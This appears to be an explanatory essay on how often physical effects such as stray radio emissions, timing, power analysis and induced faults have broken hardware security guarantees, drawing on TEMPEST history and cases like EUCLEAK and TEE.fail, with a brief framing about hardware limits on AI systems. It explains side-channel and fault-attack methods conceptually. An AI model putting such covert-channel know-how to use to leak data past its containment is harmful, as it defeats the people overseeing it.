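# How Often Newly Discovered Physical Effects Have Broken Security Guarantees, and What This Means for AI Containment

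## Hardware security guarantees and what counts as a physical break

Hardware security concerns the machine itself (its chips, memory, wiring and casing) rather than the programs that run on it. A hardware security guarantee is a promise, which the manufacturer states or users simply rely on, that a device will keep a secret, resist interference or isolate two parties from each other. A physical break is a public demonstration that a physical effect defeats the guarantee. The effects range from the stray radio signals of 1950s cipher machines to Rowhammer, a disturbance between neighbouring memory cells that researchers described in 2014.

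Some proposals for controlling AI systems rely on hardware to limit what a system can send, receive or do. Knowing how often comparable guarantees have been broken helps in judging such proposals, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as a break.

### The promise in a bank card

A modern payment card contains a chip, a small computer that stores a private key. When a customer pays, the shop's terminal sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip replies with a digital signature computed from the key. The terminal can check the signature without holding the key, according to *EMV® Security* (2025) from EMVCo, the body that maintains the chip card standard. This protection depends on the key staying in the chip, because anyone who extracts the key can build a second card that passes the same check.

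Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales' *Security IC Platform Protection Profile* (2025) sets out what the chip must withstand. A protection profile is a standard set of security requirements against which laboratories evaluate products. The German Federal Office for Information Security has certified this one, according to Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026). The chip must preserve the contents of its memories, keep protected areas confidential and run its software correctly, even against attackers with "high attack potential", a formal grade for skilled and well-equipped opponents.

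The companies assume a hostile setting. Nobody controls where a card goes after the bank issues it, and the terminal that reads the card also supplies its power and clock signal. The threats the companies consider include leakage through power use or processing time, malfunction under environmental stress, and direct probing of the circuits. They are also fairly strict about what an attacker has to achieve. They treat tampering with the chip as only a means to an end, and they count data as disclosed only if the attacker can realistically determine a meaningful block of it, allowing for errors.

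However, EMVCo describes its highest level of resistance as the ability to "withstand known attacks", and it requires regular reviews before it extends a certificate. The guarantee therefore covers only attacks the laboratory knew about when it tested the card, and a new kind of attack may later extract the key without contradicting the certificate. Banks and cardholders rely on the broader assumption that the key will stay in the card.

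### Channels, faults and threat models

A side channel is an unintended physical trace of a computation that reveals information. NIST, the US standards institute, gives execution time, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as examples in its glossary entry *side channel*. If a chip takes slightly longer to process a one in its key than a zero, anyone who can time it precisely enough learns something about the key.

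A covert channel is an unintended path that two parties use on purpose, described in NIST's *covert channel* as "cooperating entities", to transfer information in violation of the security policy. For example, a program with access to secrets can keep a shared disk busy or idle in an agreed rhythm while a program without access watches the disk. Intent distinguishes a covert channel from a side channel, though usage varies slightly, and the card chip manufacturers remark that ordinary leakage could be considered a covert channel. Even very slow channels matter. In his textbook chapter *Side Channels*, the security engineer Ross Anderson writes that designers of systems that handle several levels of secrecy used to regard one bit per second as a good result. At that rate, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes.

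Fault injection means physically stressing a device to cause errors that defeat its protection. For example, a brief disturbance in a card's power supply can make the chip skip the instruction that would have refused access. Mahmoud, Lenders and Stojilović (2022), in *Electrical-Level Attacks on CPUs, FPGAs, and GPUs*, call this an active attack because it interferes with the device, whereas someone reading a side channel only observes it. Software alone can trigger some faults, and some leaks can be measured from a distance, so neither kind of attack always requires touching the machine.

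A threat model lists the attackers and kinds of access that a guarantee claims to withstand, including what an attacker can touch. A bank card's threat model includes a criminal with a laboratory. A smartphone's, as Anderson points out, does not include a capable opponent in the next room with good radio equipment, so nobody should have been surprised when researchers extracted keys from phones that way in 2015. For machines in data centres, Mahmoud and colleagues describe threat models that range from a remote customer with ordinary user rights to someone standing at the rack. A chip that is secure under one of these models can be highly vulnerable under another.

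An air gap separates a computer from every network. People then carry data across by hand, typically on a USB drive, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes. The guarantee is that nothing else crosses the gap. But computers emit radiation, and malicious software already on the machine can shape it into a signal for a hidden receiver nearby, creating a covert channel. The guarantee therefore depends on the computer's physical emissions as well as its network connections.

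### Four situations that people lump together

A "newly discovered physical effect" could mean physics unknown to science, such as a card leaking its key through an interaction no physicist had ever described. No designer could have listed such an effect as a threat, but it is also hard to name an example. The cases people usually cite seem to belong to three other situations, in which the physics was already in textbooks and the failure lay in how people interpreted it. The following sections test this against the record.

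Sometimes people know about a physical effect but miss its relevance to security. In 1972 Anderson was learning to program on an IBM 1401 at the Glasgow Schools' Computer Centre. A radio in the machine room, tuned to the computer's clock frequency, gave out a loud whistle that varied with the data. Some users debugged their programs by ear, and a school friend wrote routines that turned the whistle into music. It did not occur to them that anyone might misuse the effect, he recalls in *Side Channels*. British and American agencies, however, had been struggling to suppress the same sort of leakage from their cipher machines since the 1950s. A case can therefore look like a discovery to one community when another has known about the effect for years.

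In other cases, specialists know about a risk but judge it impractical to exploit. Wim van Eck's 1985 paper *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* reported on two years of research at the Dutch telephone company's laboratories. Engineers had studied radio interference from electronics for decades, and most countries limited it by law. Defence specialists had known for over twenty years that the radiation could reveal data. Outside defence, people believed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could exploit it, so ordinary business machines had no protection.

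Van Eck showed that an ordinary television set with a cheap addition could display the contents of a distant computer screen. None of the screens he measured exceeded the proposed interference limits, yet he got a clear picture at about 50 metres. Those limits existed to protect radio and television reception, so meeting them did not ensure secrecy. The Dutch radio authority had received complaints from people whose televisions were picking up information from a nearby travel agency.

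The bank card's history is harder to classify. Smartcard manufacturers knew from the 1980s that information could leak through the power line, and they patented defences, but they badly underestimated how much would leak. In 1998 the cryptographer Paul Kocher presented a statistical method for recovering keys from power measurements, and every card on the market appeared vulnerable. This is closer to a risk judged impractical than to one overlooked, but Anderson also writes that the industry "had not anticipated this attack", so either classification is reasonable.

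In the remaining case, the vendor has excluded the risk from its threat model. The clearest recent example is an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs, or secure enclaves), protected areas of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published the attack, TEE.fail, which places a small piece of hardware between a server's memory and its motherboard and compromises the confidentiality of encrypted data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for the product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left unchanged the company's earlier statement that physical attacks are out of scope.

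Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. He has a point, because the attack requires access to the hardware and control of the operating system, and a data centre operator has both. But AMD had published its exclusions, so customers who read them could not say it had broken a stated promise.

TEE.fail counts as a physical break if the definition includes guarantees people rely on, but not if it is restricted to what the vendor put in writing, so a tally has to record which kind of guarantee the attack defeated. Whether an attack falls outside the threat model also doesn't reliably predict whether the vendor will fix it. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to fix another physical attack because it was outside the threat model, but AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*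 lists updates from December 2025 for an attack that also needs physical access and is also outside the threat model. AMD's exclusions extend beyond physical access too. In *TDXRay*, it describes a set of side-channel techniques as "already known, documented, and out-of-scope".

These distinctions matter for forecasting because diligence prevents some kinds of break better than others. If most breaks came from unknown physics, diligence would not reduce their number much. A buyer can find excluded risks by reading the vendor's documents, and a sceptical engineer can test whether an attack is as impractical as assumed. Missed relevance is harder to address, because somebody first has to realise that a known effect bears on the device's security.

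### What a rate needs, and what to count

A base rate for physical breaks needs a countable event, a population at risk and a period of observation, as an incidence rate does in epidemiology. *Incidence Rate*, from the US public health agency CDC, defines the rate as the number of new cases divided by the number of people at risk in a specific period. Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* uses a more precise denominator, person-time, which is the total time that people were under observation and still free of the disease.

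Suppose that ten chip designs go on sale together, that researchers watch them for ten years, and that one design is broken after four. The nine unbroken designs contribute 90 design-years and the broken one contributes four, so the rate is one break per 94 design-years, or about 1 percent a year. Real data rarely allow this calculation, because nobody keeps a register of all hardware guarantees. EMVCo comes closer than most, with more than 2,300 certificates issued and more than 900 cards evaluated, but those totals count different things and neither includes how long each product stayed in use. Time on the market is also a poor measure of exposure, because a chip that no skilled person has examined is at little risk of a public break. The denominator should instead reflect search effort, meaning how many skilled people or automated tools are looking for breaks, and for how long.

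The numerator is also hard to define, because it could be the number of new classes, variants or broken products. A new class is the first public break that uses a kind of effect not previously considered in security design. A variant is a later break that uses an effect of a known class. A broken product is a device, or line of devices, that a break defeats.

One discovery from 2024 shows how far these counts differ. Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab found that, in Infineon's cryptographic library, the time one step in computing a signature took depended on secret values. His attack, called EUCLEAK, could recover the secret key of a YubiKey, a small device used to log in to websites, with expensive equipment and a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements close to the chip. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of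 certification.

EUCLEAK adds one variant but no new class, because researchers had known about timing and electromagnetic side channels since around the turn of the century at the latest. The count of affected products is very large, since it includes every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7 and, as far as NinjaLab knows, every Infineon security chip that runs the library. A count of only the products on which the full attack has been demonstrated is narrower, because Roche demonstrated it on a YubiKey and had not checked whether it works on the electronic passports and other products that contain such chips. The 80 evaluations measure how often qualified people looked and missed the flaw, not how many products were broken.

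Public databases do not settle how to count breaks. EUCLEAK has one entry in CVE, the standard register of software and hardware vulnerabilities, however many products it affects. Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues (2025) note in *Confusing Value with Enumeration* that CVE numbers were originally just identifiers and that people have come to read more into them. In *Buying Into the Bias*, jericho (2013) uses the term "abstraction bias" for the effect of databases' rules for assigning identifiers. If one database splits a flaw into five entries and another records the same flaw as one, their totals will differ.

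Broken products are the right unit to count when asking whether a particular device will fail, while new classes, which are much rarer, are the better measure of whether a designer's list of threats was complete. The later section on how often and how fast guarantees break therefore estimates their rates separately.

### Why the kinds of evidence disagree

The evidence comes from sources meant to answer different questions. Government archives show what officials knew, but the records become public late and in pieces. NATO had secret standards for emission security by 1980 and declassified them only in 2000. The first publicly known break may therefore come decades after the first actual one. Laboratory experiments show that a break is possible, but not how common the weakness is. They are also subject to what jericho calls publication bias, because researchers choose what to examine and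 how much of it to publish.

Measurements across a population of devices give a frequency only for an effect that is already known. Audits have much the same limit, because engineers search many designs for relatives of a known flaw, as they did after the discovery of Spectre, a data leak caused by processors guessing which instructions to run next. A case series collects breaks as they are discovered, but it usually lacks a count of the devices that stayed secure. Mathematical proofs can cover every attack within a model and still miss attacks that the model leaves out. Researchers proved the protocol behind secure web connections sound in the late 1990s, but Anderson counts about one attack a year on its implementations since then, mostly through side channels.

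Field reports cover only the attacks that someone noticed and disclosed, so they probably undercount, but they can still correct the other evidence. Van Eck found that eavesdropping on screens was cheap, and NATO governments were already spending billions of dollars a year on shielding. *Side Channels* reports that after the Cold War, people started to realise that usually nobody had been listening. Counting demonstrated breaks would therefore give a very different rate for this effect than counting attacks in actual use, and both rates could be accurate.

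## Declassified records: how governments learned that machines leak signals

Armies met the problem before electronic computers existed. Nineteenth-century telephone engineers knew that a call on one line could be heard on a neighbouring line, and they reduced this crosstalk by crossing the wires over at intervals. According to Anderson's *Side Channels*, the military became aware of crosstalk in 1884–85. Yet in Flanders in 1914, troops ran field telephone lines for miles parallel to enemy trenches a few hundred yards away. They used a single wire to halve the weight of the cable and returned the current through the ground, and some of that current reached the other side's telephones.

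Listening posts soon followed, and by 1915 valve amplifiers had extended their range to about 90 metres for speech and 270 metres for Morse code. Abandoned telegraph wire in no man's land leaked so much traffic that soldiers died clearing it away. By 1916 earth-return circuits were no longer used within about 2.7 kilometres of the front. Anderson's account is a modern summary rather than a wartime record. If it is right, soldiers had known of the effect for 30 years and engineers already had a fix, but changing the cables still took about two years of war.

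### The Bell mixer

In the Second World War, US forces protected much of their teletype traffic with one-time tape. A machine called a mixer combined each character of a message with one from a random tape. If the tape stays secret and nobody reuses it, no mathematical attack can recover the message. Bell Telephone supplied the mixer, the 131-B2, and assured the military that it was secure.

The story of its failure comes from *TEMPEST*, an internal history by the NSA, the US code-making and code-breaking agency. TEMPEST was the agency's cover name for stray signals that give away data. In 1943, a researcher testing a mixer at a Bell laboratory happened to notice that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the building showed a spike each time the machine stepped. When he examined the spikes closely, he found he could read the message.

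Bell told the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch. Its officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building in New York across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre, about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the text.

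Within about six months, Bell had identified three ways the signals escaped and suggested three basic remedies: shielding, filtering and masking them with other signals. It then built a modified mixer, but suppressing the signals meant almost sealing the machine in. The modified mixer overheated and was hard to maintain, and the Signal Corps rejected it. Instead, the Corps advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. The edge of such a zone is only about 50 feet from its centre, and Bell had just read the traffic from 80 feet away.

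The Army forgot about the problem after the war, when most of the people involved returned to civilian life and their files were scattered or destroyed. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the leak in the same model of mixer, reading plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. NSA's predecessor then told intelligence stations to control the area for 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once so that their signals blurred together, or get a waiver. NSA admits that the 200-foot distance was arbitrary, chosen because it was the largest zone most stations could reasonably maintain.

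In the early 1950s, Britain also discovered that eavesdroppers could pick up plain text up to 200 yards from a cipher machine. *Whitehall wiring* (Aldrich, 2012) describes this as "more correctly the rediscovery" of the effect. Several British machines were potentially vulnerable, including the much admired Rockex II. In response, the government created a separate communications security agency in 1953.

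### Why a switching circuit radiates

An electric current produces a magnetic field. When the current changes, the field changes too, and some of the energy travels away as a radio wave. A steady current radiates nothing, but relays and digital circuits work by switching currents on and off, so they emit radio waves.

Abrupt switching spreads the energy over many frequencies. Mathematically, a current that switches on and off *f* times a second in a perfect square pattern is a steady part plus a sum of smooth waves at *f*, 3*f*, 5*f* and so on, with strengths in the proportion 1, 1/3, 1/5. The higher frequencies are weaker, but small circuits radiate them much better. For a small loop of wire, the field at a distance is roughly proportional to

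*I* × *A* × *f*² / *r*

where *I* is the current, *A* the area of the loop, *f* the frequency and *r* the distance. These two tendencies offset each other, so the radiation from digital equipment can stay about equally strong up to several hundred megahertz, as van Eck explained.

A machine's radiation leaks data when it varies with that data. Otherwise, it reveals only that the machine is running. A teletype encodes each character as five on-or-off units, each represented by a relay in the machine. The relays did not move at exactly the same moment, so an eavesdropper could tell them apart and reconstruct the character, according to the Crypto Museum, an online collection on cipher machines.

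Shielding works because the field drives currents in the metal, which create an opposing field and turn some of the energy into heat. Each extra millimetre removes about the same fraction of what remains, so protection measured in decibels, a logarithmic scale, grows almost in proportion to thickness. A sealed metal box would shield very well, but people need to see the screen, reach the keyboard, plug in cables and let heat out. Van Eck estimated that protecting a display properly could double or triple its price.

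Cables need filters because a power or signal line can carry fast-changing stray currents out of the building. A filter lets the slower, wanted current through and blocks the stray currents. This filtering is harder when the wanted signal also changes fast.

Distance weakens a leaked signal because the wave spreads out. Far from the source, doubling the distance cuts the power to a quarter, and very close to the source the field falls off even faster. Background noise stays the same, so the signal eventually sinks below it. The range isn't fixed, though, because a better aerial or receiver can pick up the signal from farther away. How well a safety zone protects against eavesdropping therefore depends on how accurately its designers guessed the eavesdropper's equipment.

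### The effort to quiet cipher machines

NSA's engineers examined every other cipher machine in use and found that all of them radiated. In machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line also fluctuated with the number of rotors moving, which gave an eavesdropper another signal to analyze.

The leak was hard to fix. Engineers modified teletypes to operate all the relays together, which produced one spike per character instead of five, but the size of the spike still depended on the character, and analysts could still read it quickly. A ten-wire system was supposed to make every character look identical from outside, but nobody could keep it balanced. Engineers also tried replacing electricity with hydraulics. By 1955 none of these repairs had worked very well, and other engineers were finding new leaks, including sound, faster than anyone could suppress the old ones.

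The breakthrough came in late 1956, when the US Naval Research Laboratory weakened the signal at its source by building circuits that ran at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120. In tests, signals that could in theory have been exploited at half a mile were undetectable beyond 20 feet. But network operators feared that low voltages would be unreliable, so the next machines offered a choice of voltage levels, and almost all installations lacked full suppression. *Side Channels* dates a "reasonably well protected" American cipher machine to 1957, 14 years after the spike in Bell's laboratory. The physics was simple by then, but it took much longer to retrofit equipment and persuade people to accept the inconvenience.

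### The French embassy and other targets

In 1960 the British prime minister ordered surveillance of the French embassy in London during negotiations about joining the European Economic Community. Scientists from the security service noticed that the embassy's enciphered traffic carried a faint second signal, which was the plain text. They built equipment to recover it, so the strength of the French cipher made no difference. A cipher machine handles the plain and enciphered text in the same case, so traces of the plain text can leak onto the outgoing line.

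The operation, STOCKADE, let MI5 and GCHQ, Britain's domestic security and signals intelligence services, read the embassy's traffic from 1960 to 1963, according to the Crypto Museum. The public learned of it in 1987 from the memoir of Peter Wright, a former MI5 scientist who took part and may have exaggerated. His account is still stronger evidence of practical danger than any laboratory test, because it concerns real messages over several years. It is unclear how much Britain gained, since France vetoed its application in January 1963.

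Soviet services used the same weakness to read encrypted messages from the British embassy in Moscow, exploiting stray signals from Rockex machines. NSA had suspected such operations for years, on more circumstantial evidence. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found an aerial hidden under the eaves of a hospital about 100 feet from his cipher centre, and it had vanished by the next day. The Soviet Union had also published limits on radio interference in 1954 that were much stricter for teletypes than for industrial motors, although the motors produced more interference. NSA's historian asks why. One plausible answer is that Soviet engineers already knew that teletypes leaked information, in which case a published standard contained a clue three decades before van Eck.

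Anderson writes that the United States and Britain gave their European allies selective and incomplete advice about these leaks in order to keep spying on them. Aldrich's book *GCHQ*, quoted in the blog post *Dilemma of offense versus defense*, describes a conflict for the agencies, which wanted to read the traffic of minor allies and neutral countries but would lose access with every warning they gave. Agencies that benefit from a leak have a reason to keep it out of the public record, so the long secrecy was partly deliberate.

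### The gap between secret and public knowledge

In 1967, Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation briefly mentioned in the open literature that computer data might leak. Van Eck's team demonstrated this to the general public in 1985. Besides taking measurements on a test site, the team parked a car outside a building where someone was using a word processor and photographed the text as it appeared on their own television. In February 1985 they repeated this in London with the BBC, in daylight, and nobody asked what they were doing, though many people watched.

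Van Eck estimated that an ordinary television receiver could pick up signals from a display in a plastic case at up to about a kilometre, or from one in a metal case at up to 200 metres. He extrapolated these figures from measured ranges of 50 metres for plastic cases and 10 metres for metal ones.

NSA had known for some time that screens leak signals. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of lectures for the agency's newcomers, explains that displays had made the problem much easier to demonstrate. Testers who used to show sceptical administrators meaningless squiggles could now recover the contents of an administrator's own screen instantly from hundreds of yards away, and hand over a legible copy.

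| Knowledge | Known in secret | Known in public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray signals reveal a machine's data: first public mention | 1943 | 1967 | 24 years |
| Stray signals reveal a machine's data: widely noticed public demonstration | 1943 | 1985 | 42 years |
| An eavesdropper can read a screen from a distance | 1981 or earlier | 1985 | at least 4 years |
| Britain reads French embassy traffic through a leak | 1960 | 1987 | 27 years |

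The 42-year figure seems the most useful for judging how long an ordinary buyer could have relied on a false assumption. The much smaller gap for screens shows that public researchers can catch up quickly once a technology is in every office. Van Eck's figure for how long defence specialists had known, over twenty years, was about half the true one. This suggests that outsiders struggle to judge how far behind they are.

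The dates also affect any base rate. Dating breaks by their first public demonstration would place this class in 1985, more than four decades after it first defeated working equipment. Using that date to calculate time to break would make hardware look far more durable than it was.

Public research grew in the 1990s. *Side Channels* describes flat screens as generally easy to snoop on too, although people expected them to be safer because they have no high-voltage beam. In a typical laptop, the cable through the hinge carries the picture as a fast stream of data, and the Cambridge researcher Markus Kuhn reconstructed a laptop's display from several rooms away, through three plasterboard walls. In 2002 Joe Loughry and David Umphress reported that data can also leak through light, because indicator lights on some communications equipment flickered in step with it.

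### What the archives leave out

NSA's history of TEMPEST shows the limits of declassified evidence. Jeffrey Friedman wrote it for the Summer 1972 issue of the agency's classified journal *Cryptologic Spectrum* (Schneier, 2009, *The Discovery of TEMPEST*). The Crypto Museum says NSA approved its partial release on 29 September 2007, 35 years after publication, but Interference Technology's *National Security Agency Declassifies Report on TEMPEST* gives the date as 29 April 2008. NSA may have approved the release on the first date and published the declassified version on the second, but neither source explains the difference.

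The released copy of the 1972 article discusses radiated signals, conducted signals, magnetic fields, power-line fluctuations and sound. Censors removed the text under three other headings, "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies". If each heading stands for one kind of leak, the public has an account of five out of eight. Those eight come from a single article, and NSA kept finding more. Boak complained in 1981 that whenever the agency seemed to have the problem under control, "some new class of problems arises".

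Later releases can fill some gaps. NSA's 1973 communications security lectures came out in 2008 and again, with more text, in 2015. Schneier (2015) points out in *NSA Lectures on Communications Security from 1973* that the published file includes both versions, so readers can see what the censors withheld in 2008. Boak's 1981 volume appeared in October 2015.

Declassified records are the best available evidence that people exploited leaks in practice, and they show why institutions were slow to act. They cannot provide a complete count, because outsiders don't know how many cases remain classified, how many the victims never noticed, or how many were lost from the record, like the Army's wartime files. Counts from archives are therefore minimums, and a year with no released cases may still have had breaks.

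### How far TEMPEST counts as a success

A more favourable reading of this history is that engineers found a leak, worked out its causes and turned the remedies into standards. In the NATO zone system, equipment rated Zone 0 should reveal nothing to an eavesdropper one metre away. The corresponding distances are 20 metres for Zone 1, 120 for Zone 2 and 1,200 for Zone 3. Ordinary commercial equipment usually falls in Zone 2, so an organisation can keep its most sensitive work well inside the perimeter and pay for shielding only where necessary. Some remedies are also inexpensive. Anderson and Kuhn found that slightly blurring the text on older screens, a change users hardly noticed, improved protection by a whole zone.

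Known attacks are also rare. According to *Side Channels*, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the main American targets for TEMPEST eavesdropping were the diplomatic missions to the United Nations in New York. Even there, the United States used it only against the handful of countries whose computers it could not infect with malware.

But that last detail weakens the case that shielding worked, since it suggests that eavesdroppers moved on mostly because hacking was easier. If a target blocked hacking, they could return to intercepting leaked signals.

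Internal assessments were also less confident than the existence of a standard suggests. By 1981, NSA and the armed services had about 250 people working on TEMPEST and were spending three to five million dollars a year on research and development. Boak still judged that the agency's earlier confidence "may have been too sanguine". New computers were spreading faster than his colleagues could track, most had little protection, and some test schedules had fallen two years behind.

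Secrecy did further damage, because civilian manufacturers could not follow a standard they were not allowed to read. In October 2006, 21 years after van Eck's paper, Dutch campaigners showed that they could eavesdrop from several tens of metres away on the voting machine that collected 90 percent of the country's ballots. The government then required voting machines to meet Zone 1 with an extra margin of 12 decibels, which is a factor of 16 in power. Since power falls with the square of distance, this shortens the safe distance by a factor of four, from 20 metres to five. The standard was usable, but it did not protect Dutch voters until the government required it.

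## Laboratory discoveries: timing, power, induced faults, sound and light

In the 1990s, university and company researchers began to publish regularly on leaks. Unlike the intelligence agencies, they reported what they had measured, on which device, and how often the attack worked. Six of their discoveries, made public between 1995 and 2019, involved kinds of physical effects that few designers had planned for.

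### A lock that reveals its code

Suppose an electronic lock has a four-digit code, so trying every combination takes up to 10,000 guesses. The lock compares the digits one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so a guess that starts with more correct digits takes slightly longer to fail. An intruder who can measure that difference can try the ten possible first digits, keep the slowest, and do the same for the second and third. Finding the last digit takes at most ten more guesses, for a total of at most 40.

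The manufacturer's figure of 10,000 combinations is still correct. But the delay lets the intruder find each digit separately, so a code of *n* digits takes at most 10 × *n* guesses instead of 10 to the power *n*. A longer code hardly helps, because an eight-digit code has 100 million combinations but takes at most 80 guesses.

One repair is to compare all the digits every time and answer only at the end. Programmers call software written this way constant-time code. Another repair is to add a random delay, but the intruder can average out the delay by repeating each guess.

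### Timing

Kocher (1995), in *Announce*, told readers of a cryptography mailing list that computers holding secret keys could have much the same weakness. His targets included RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used public-key cryptography methods. Their users relied on the mathematical guarantee that nobody knew a practical way to compute the secret key from public information.

Kocher's 1996 paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, showed that accidental variations in timing could reveal an entire cryptographic key. Specialists already knew that programs could pass secrets to each other through timing, but accidental variations seemed less dangerous. Kocher wrote that intuition might suggest they would reveal only a little, such as how many ones the key contained.

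Running times vary because programmers speed up their software by skipping unnecessary work, and because some instructions and memory accesses take longer than others. In a simple RSA program, the computer works through the bits of the key in order and performs an extra multiplication whenever a bit is one. The duration of that multiplication depends on the message, so an attacker can predict how the times should vary across many messages for each possible value of the next bit. The correct value fits the measurements better.

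Kocher tested the idea on an ordinary PC with a 120-MHz Pentium processor. A complete operation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a millisecond, or one part in 1,800. He calculated that with 250 timings, an attacker could tell a correct guess about a small piece of the key from an incorrect one 84 percent of the time. In 2,450 trials, the success rate was 88.5 percent. Occasional errors matter little, because after a wrong guess the later predictions stop matching the timings, and the attacker can go back and correct it.

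Kocher worked under favourable test conditions because he could measure times very accurately on his own machine. He had studied only a few systems in detail, and he described his attacks on some common, faster versions of RSA as "currently theoretical". He also listed other likely sources of leakage, including the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that makes some data quicker to reach. Caches became important in later attacks on processors.

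Constant-time code was the obvious defence, but Kocher warned that it would be hard to write. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, can reintroduce timing differences that the programmer removed, and so can caches. Constant-time code is also slow, because every operation has to take as long as the slowest one.

Random delays are easier to add but protect less than they seem to. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, a system whose times vary by 10 milliseconds can be broken with 1,000 measurements. Adding a delay that varies by a second makes the noise 100 times larger, so the attacker needs 10,000 times as many measurements, or 10 million. Few attackers could collect that many, but cryptographers usually want a much larger margin. The delay would also make users wait several seconds for every operation.

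Kocher preferred a technique called blinding. The computer multiplies each message by a secret random number before using the key, then removes the effect afterwards. The attacker doesn't know which number the computer is processing, so can't predict how long each step should take. Blinding adds little computing time. Kocher acknowledged that it doesn't provably prevent every timing attack, and the average duration can still reveal how many ones the key contains.

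These defences work where programmers apply them to every step that handles a secret, but programmers have often missed a step, as Infineon did in the library that EUCLEAK exploited. Some processors have also undermined code that was constant-time on paper, which the later section on security proofs covers.

### Induced faults

Timing attacks work on computers that function correctly, but *On the Importance of Checking Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1996) described how a computer's mistakes can reveal its secret key. Designers had assumed that a device would keep its key secret as long as it gave out only correct results, and had paid less attention to what incorrect results would reveal.

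An RSA key depends on two large prime numbers. Their product is public, but anyone who can split it into the two primes can work out the secret key. Most devices calculate a signature in two halves, one for each prime, and then combine them, which is about four times faster than the direct method. If an error affects only one half, the difference between the correct and faulty signatures is a multiple of one prime but not of the other.

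For example, suppose the public product is 77, the correct signature is 30 and the faulty one is 52. The two signatures differ by 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, which is one of the secret primes. Computers can find such common divisors quickly even for numbers hundreds of digits long, so a single error is enough to expose the key.

*On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), an expanded version, estimates how many faulty results an attacker needs to break other schemes. The number is about 1,000 for the slower way of calculating RSA signatures. For two methods of proving one's identity, it is about 10 (Fiat–Shamir) and about 10,000 (Schnorr). An attacker could cause the errors, but so could a design flaw in the processor, static electricity or heat. In one of the paper's scenarios, a computer at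 a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites, makes one rare mistake and sends out a faulty certificate. Whoever receives it may be able to recover the authority's signing key.

This work was all mathematical, and Boneh and colleagues knew of no published physical experiment. They expected that causing useful errors in a smartcard would probably cost more than it gained, because most cards contained tamper sensors. Sergei Skorobogatov and Ross Anderson later used light to flip individual bits in the memory of smartcards and other small chips. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) reports in its review of earlier work that other researchers extended the technique to extract secret keys. A tally of physical breaks should arguably date this class from the first physical experiment, not from 1996, although designers had good reason to act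 on the theory.

Engineers already took precautions against computing errors in the memories of large computers and on satellites that cross the Van Allen radiation belt. Boneh and colleagues remarked that these engineers might not know their techniques were also critical for cryptography. A US standard for cryptographic equipment suggested that hardware faults could compromise security, but Boneh and colleagues considered the self-tests it required insufficient.

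"On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults" (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) recommends checking every result before releasing it and adding error-detecting bits to any secret values that a device stores between steps. A correct check stops the paper's attack on RSA, because the attacker needs a faulty signature and the device never releases one. But the check is also a computation, so someone who can make a chip skip an instruction may be able to make it skip the check.

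### Power consumption

Kocher and his company, Cryptography Research, also tested the guarantee that a smartcard would keep its key secret. In *Differential Power Analysis*, Kocher (1998) announced an attack that had worked on every card they tried.

Transistors use power when they switch, so a chip's power consumption depends on the operation it is performing and, to a lesser extent, on the data. Some of the differences are large enough to see on a graph. In the full paper *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun point out that programs usually take a different path when a comparison finds a mismatch, which noticeably changes power consumption. The four-digit lock would therefore probably fail here too. Even if it waited a fixed time before answering, its power consumption could reveal when it had stopped comparing digits.

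Other differences are much smaller. In one measurement, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the normal fluctuation at that moment. Averaging *m* measurements makes such a signal visible, because fluctuations unrelated to the key shrink in proportion to 1/√*m* while the part that depends on the key stays the same size. A hundred times as many measurements reduce the noise by a factor of ten. A refined version of the method needed fewer than 15 measurements for most smartcards.

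By 1999 Cryptography Research had extracted keys from almost 50 products. Of the six discoveries, this one had the broadest evidence that the weakness was common. The company had patents pending on defences, so it stood to gain from the alarm, but the industry evidently believed the result. According to *Side Channels*, the discovery delayed the introduction of smartcards in banking and elsewhere by two to three years.

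The surprise is odd, because smartcard manufacturers had known about power leakage since the 1980s. Kocher and colleagues blamed the division of labour between cipher designers, programmers and hardware engineers. These groups often didn't understand or review each other's work, so each made assumptions the others could have corrected.

Manufacturers can use quieter circuits or shielding to weaken the signal, but they can't eliminate it, and a patient attacker can compensate by taking more measurements. Manufacturers can also add noise or vary the order of operations. Kocher and colleagues were wary of these two methods because several vulnerable products had passed reviews in which the testers analysed the data too crudely. They recommended that testers be able to turn both off.

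Masking applies the idea behind blinding to the values inside a calculation. To mask a secret bit, the chip draws a random bit and computes a second bit that is one if the secret and random bits differ. It then works with these two bits instead of the secret. Each is equally likely to be zero or one, so power measurements of either bit alone reveal nothing about the secret. An attacker has to combine measurements of both, each with its own noise.

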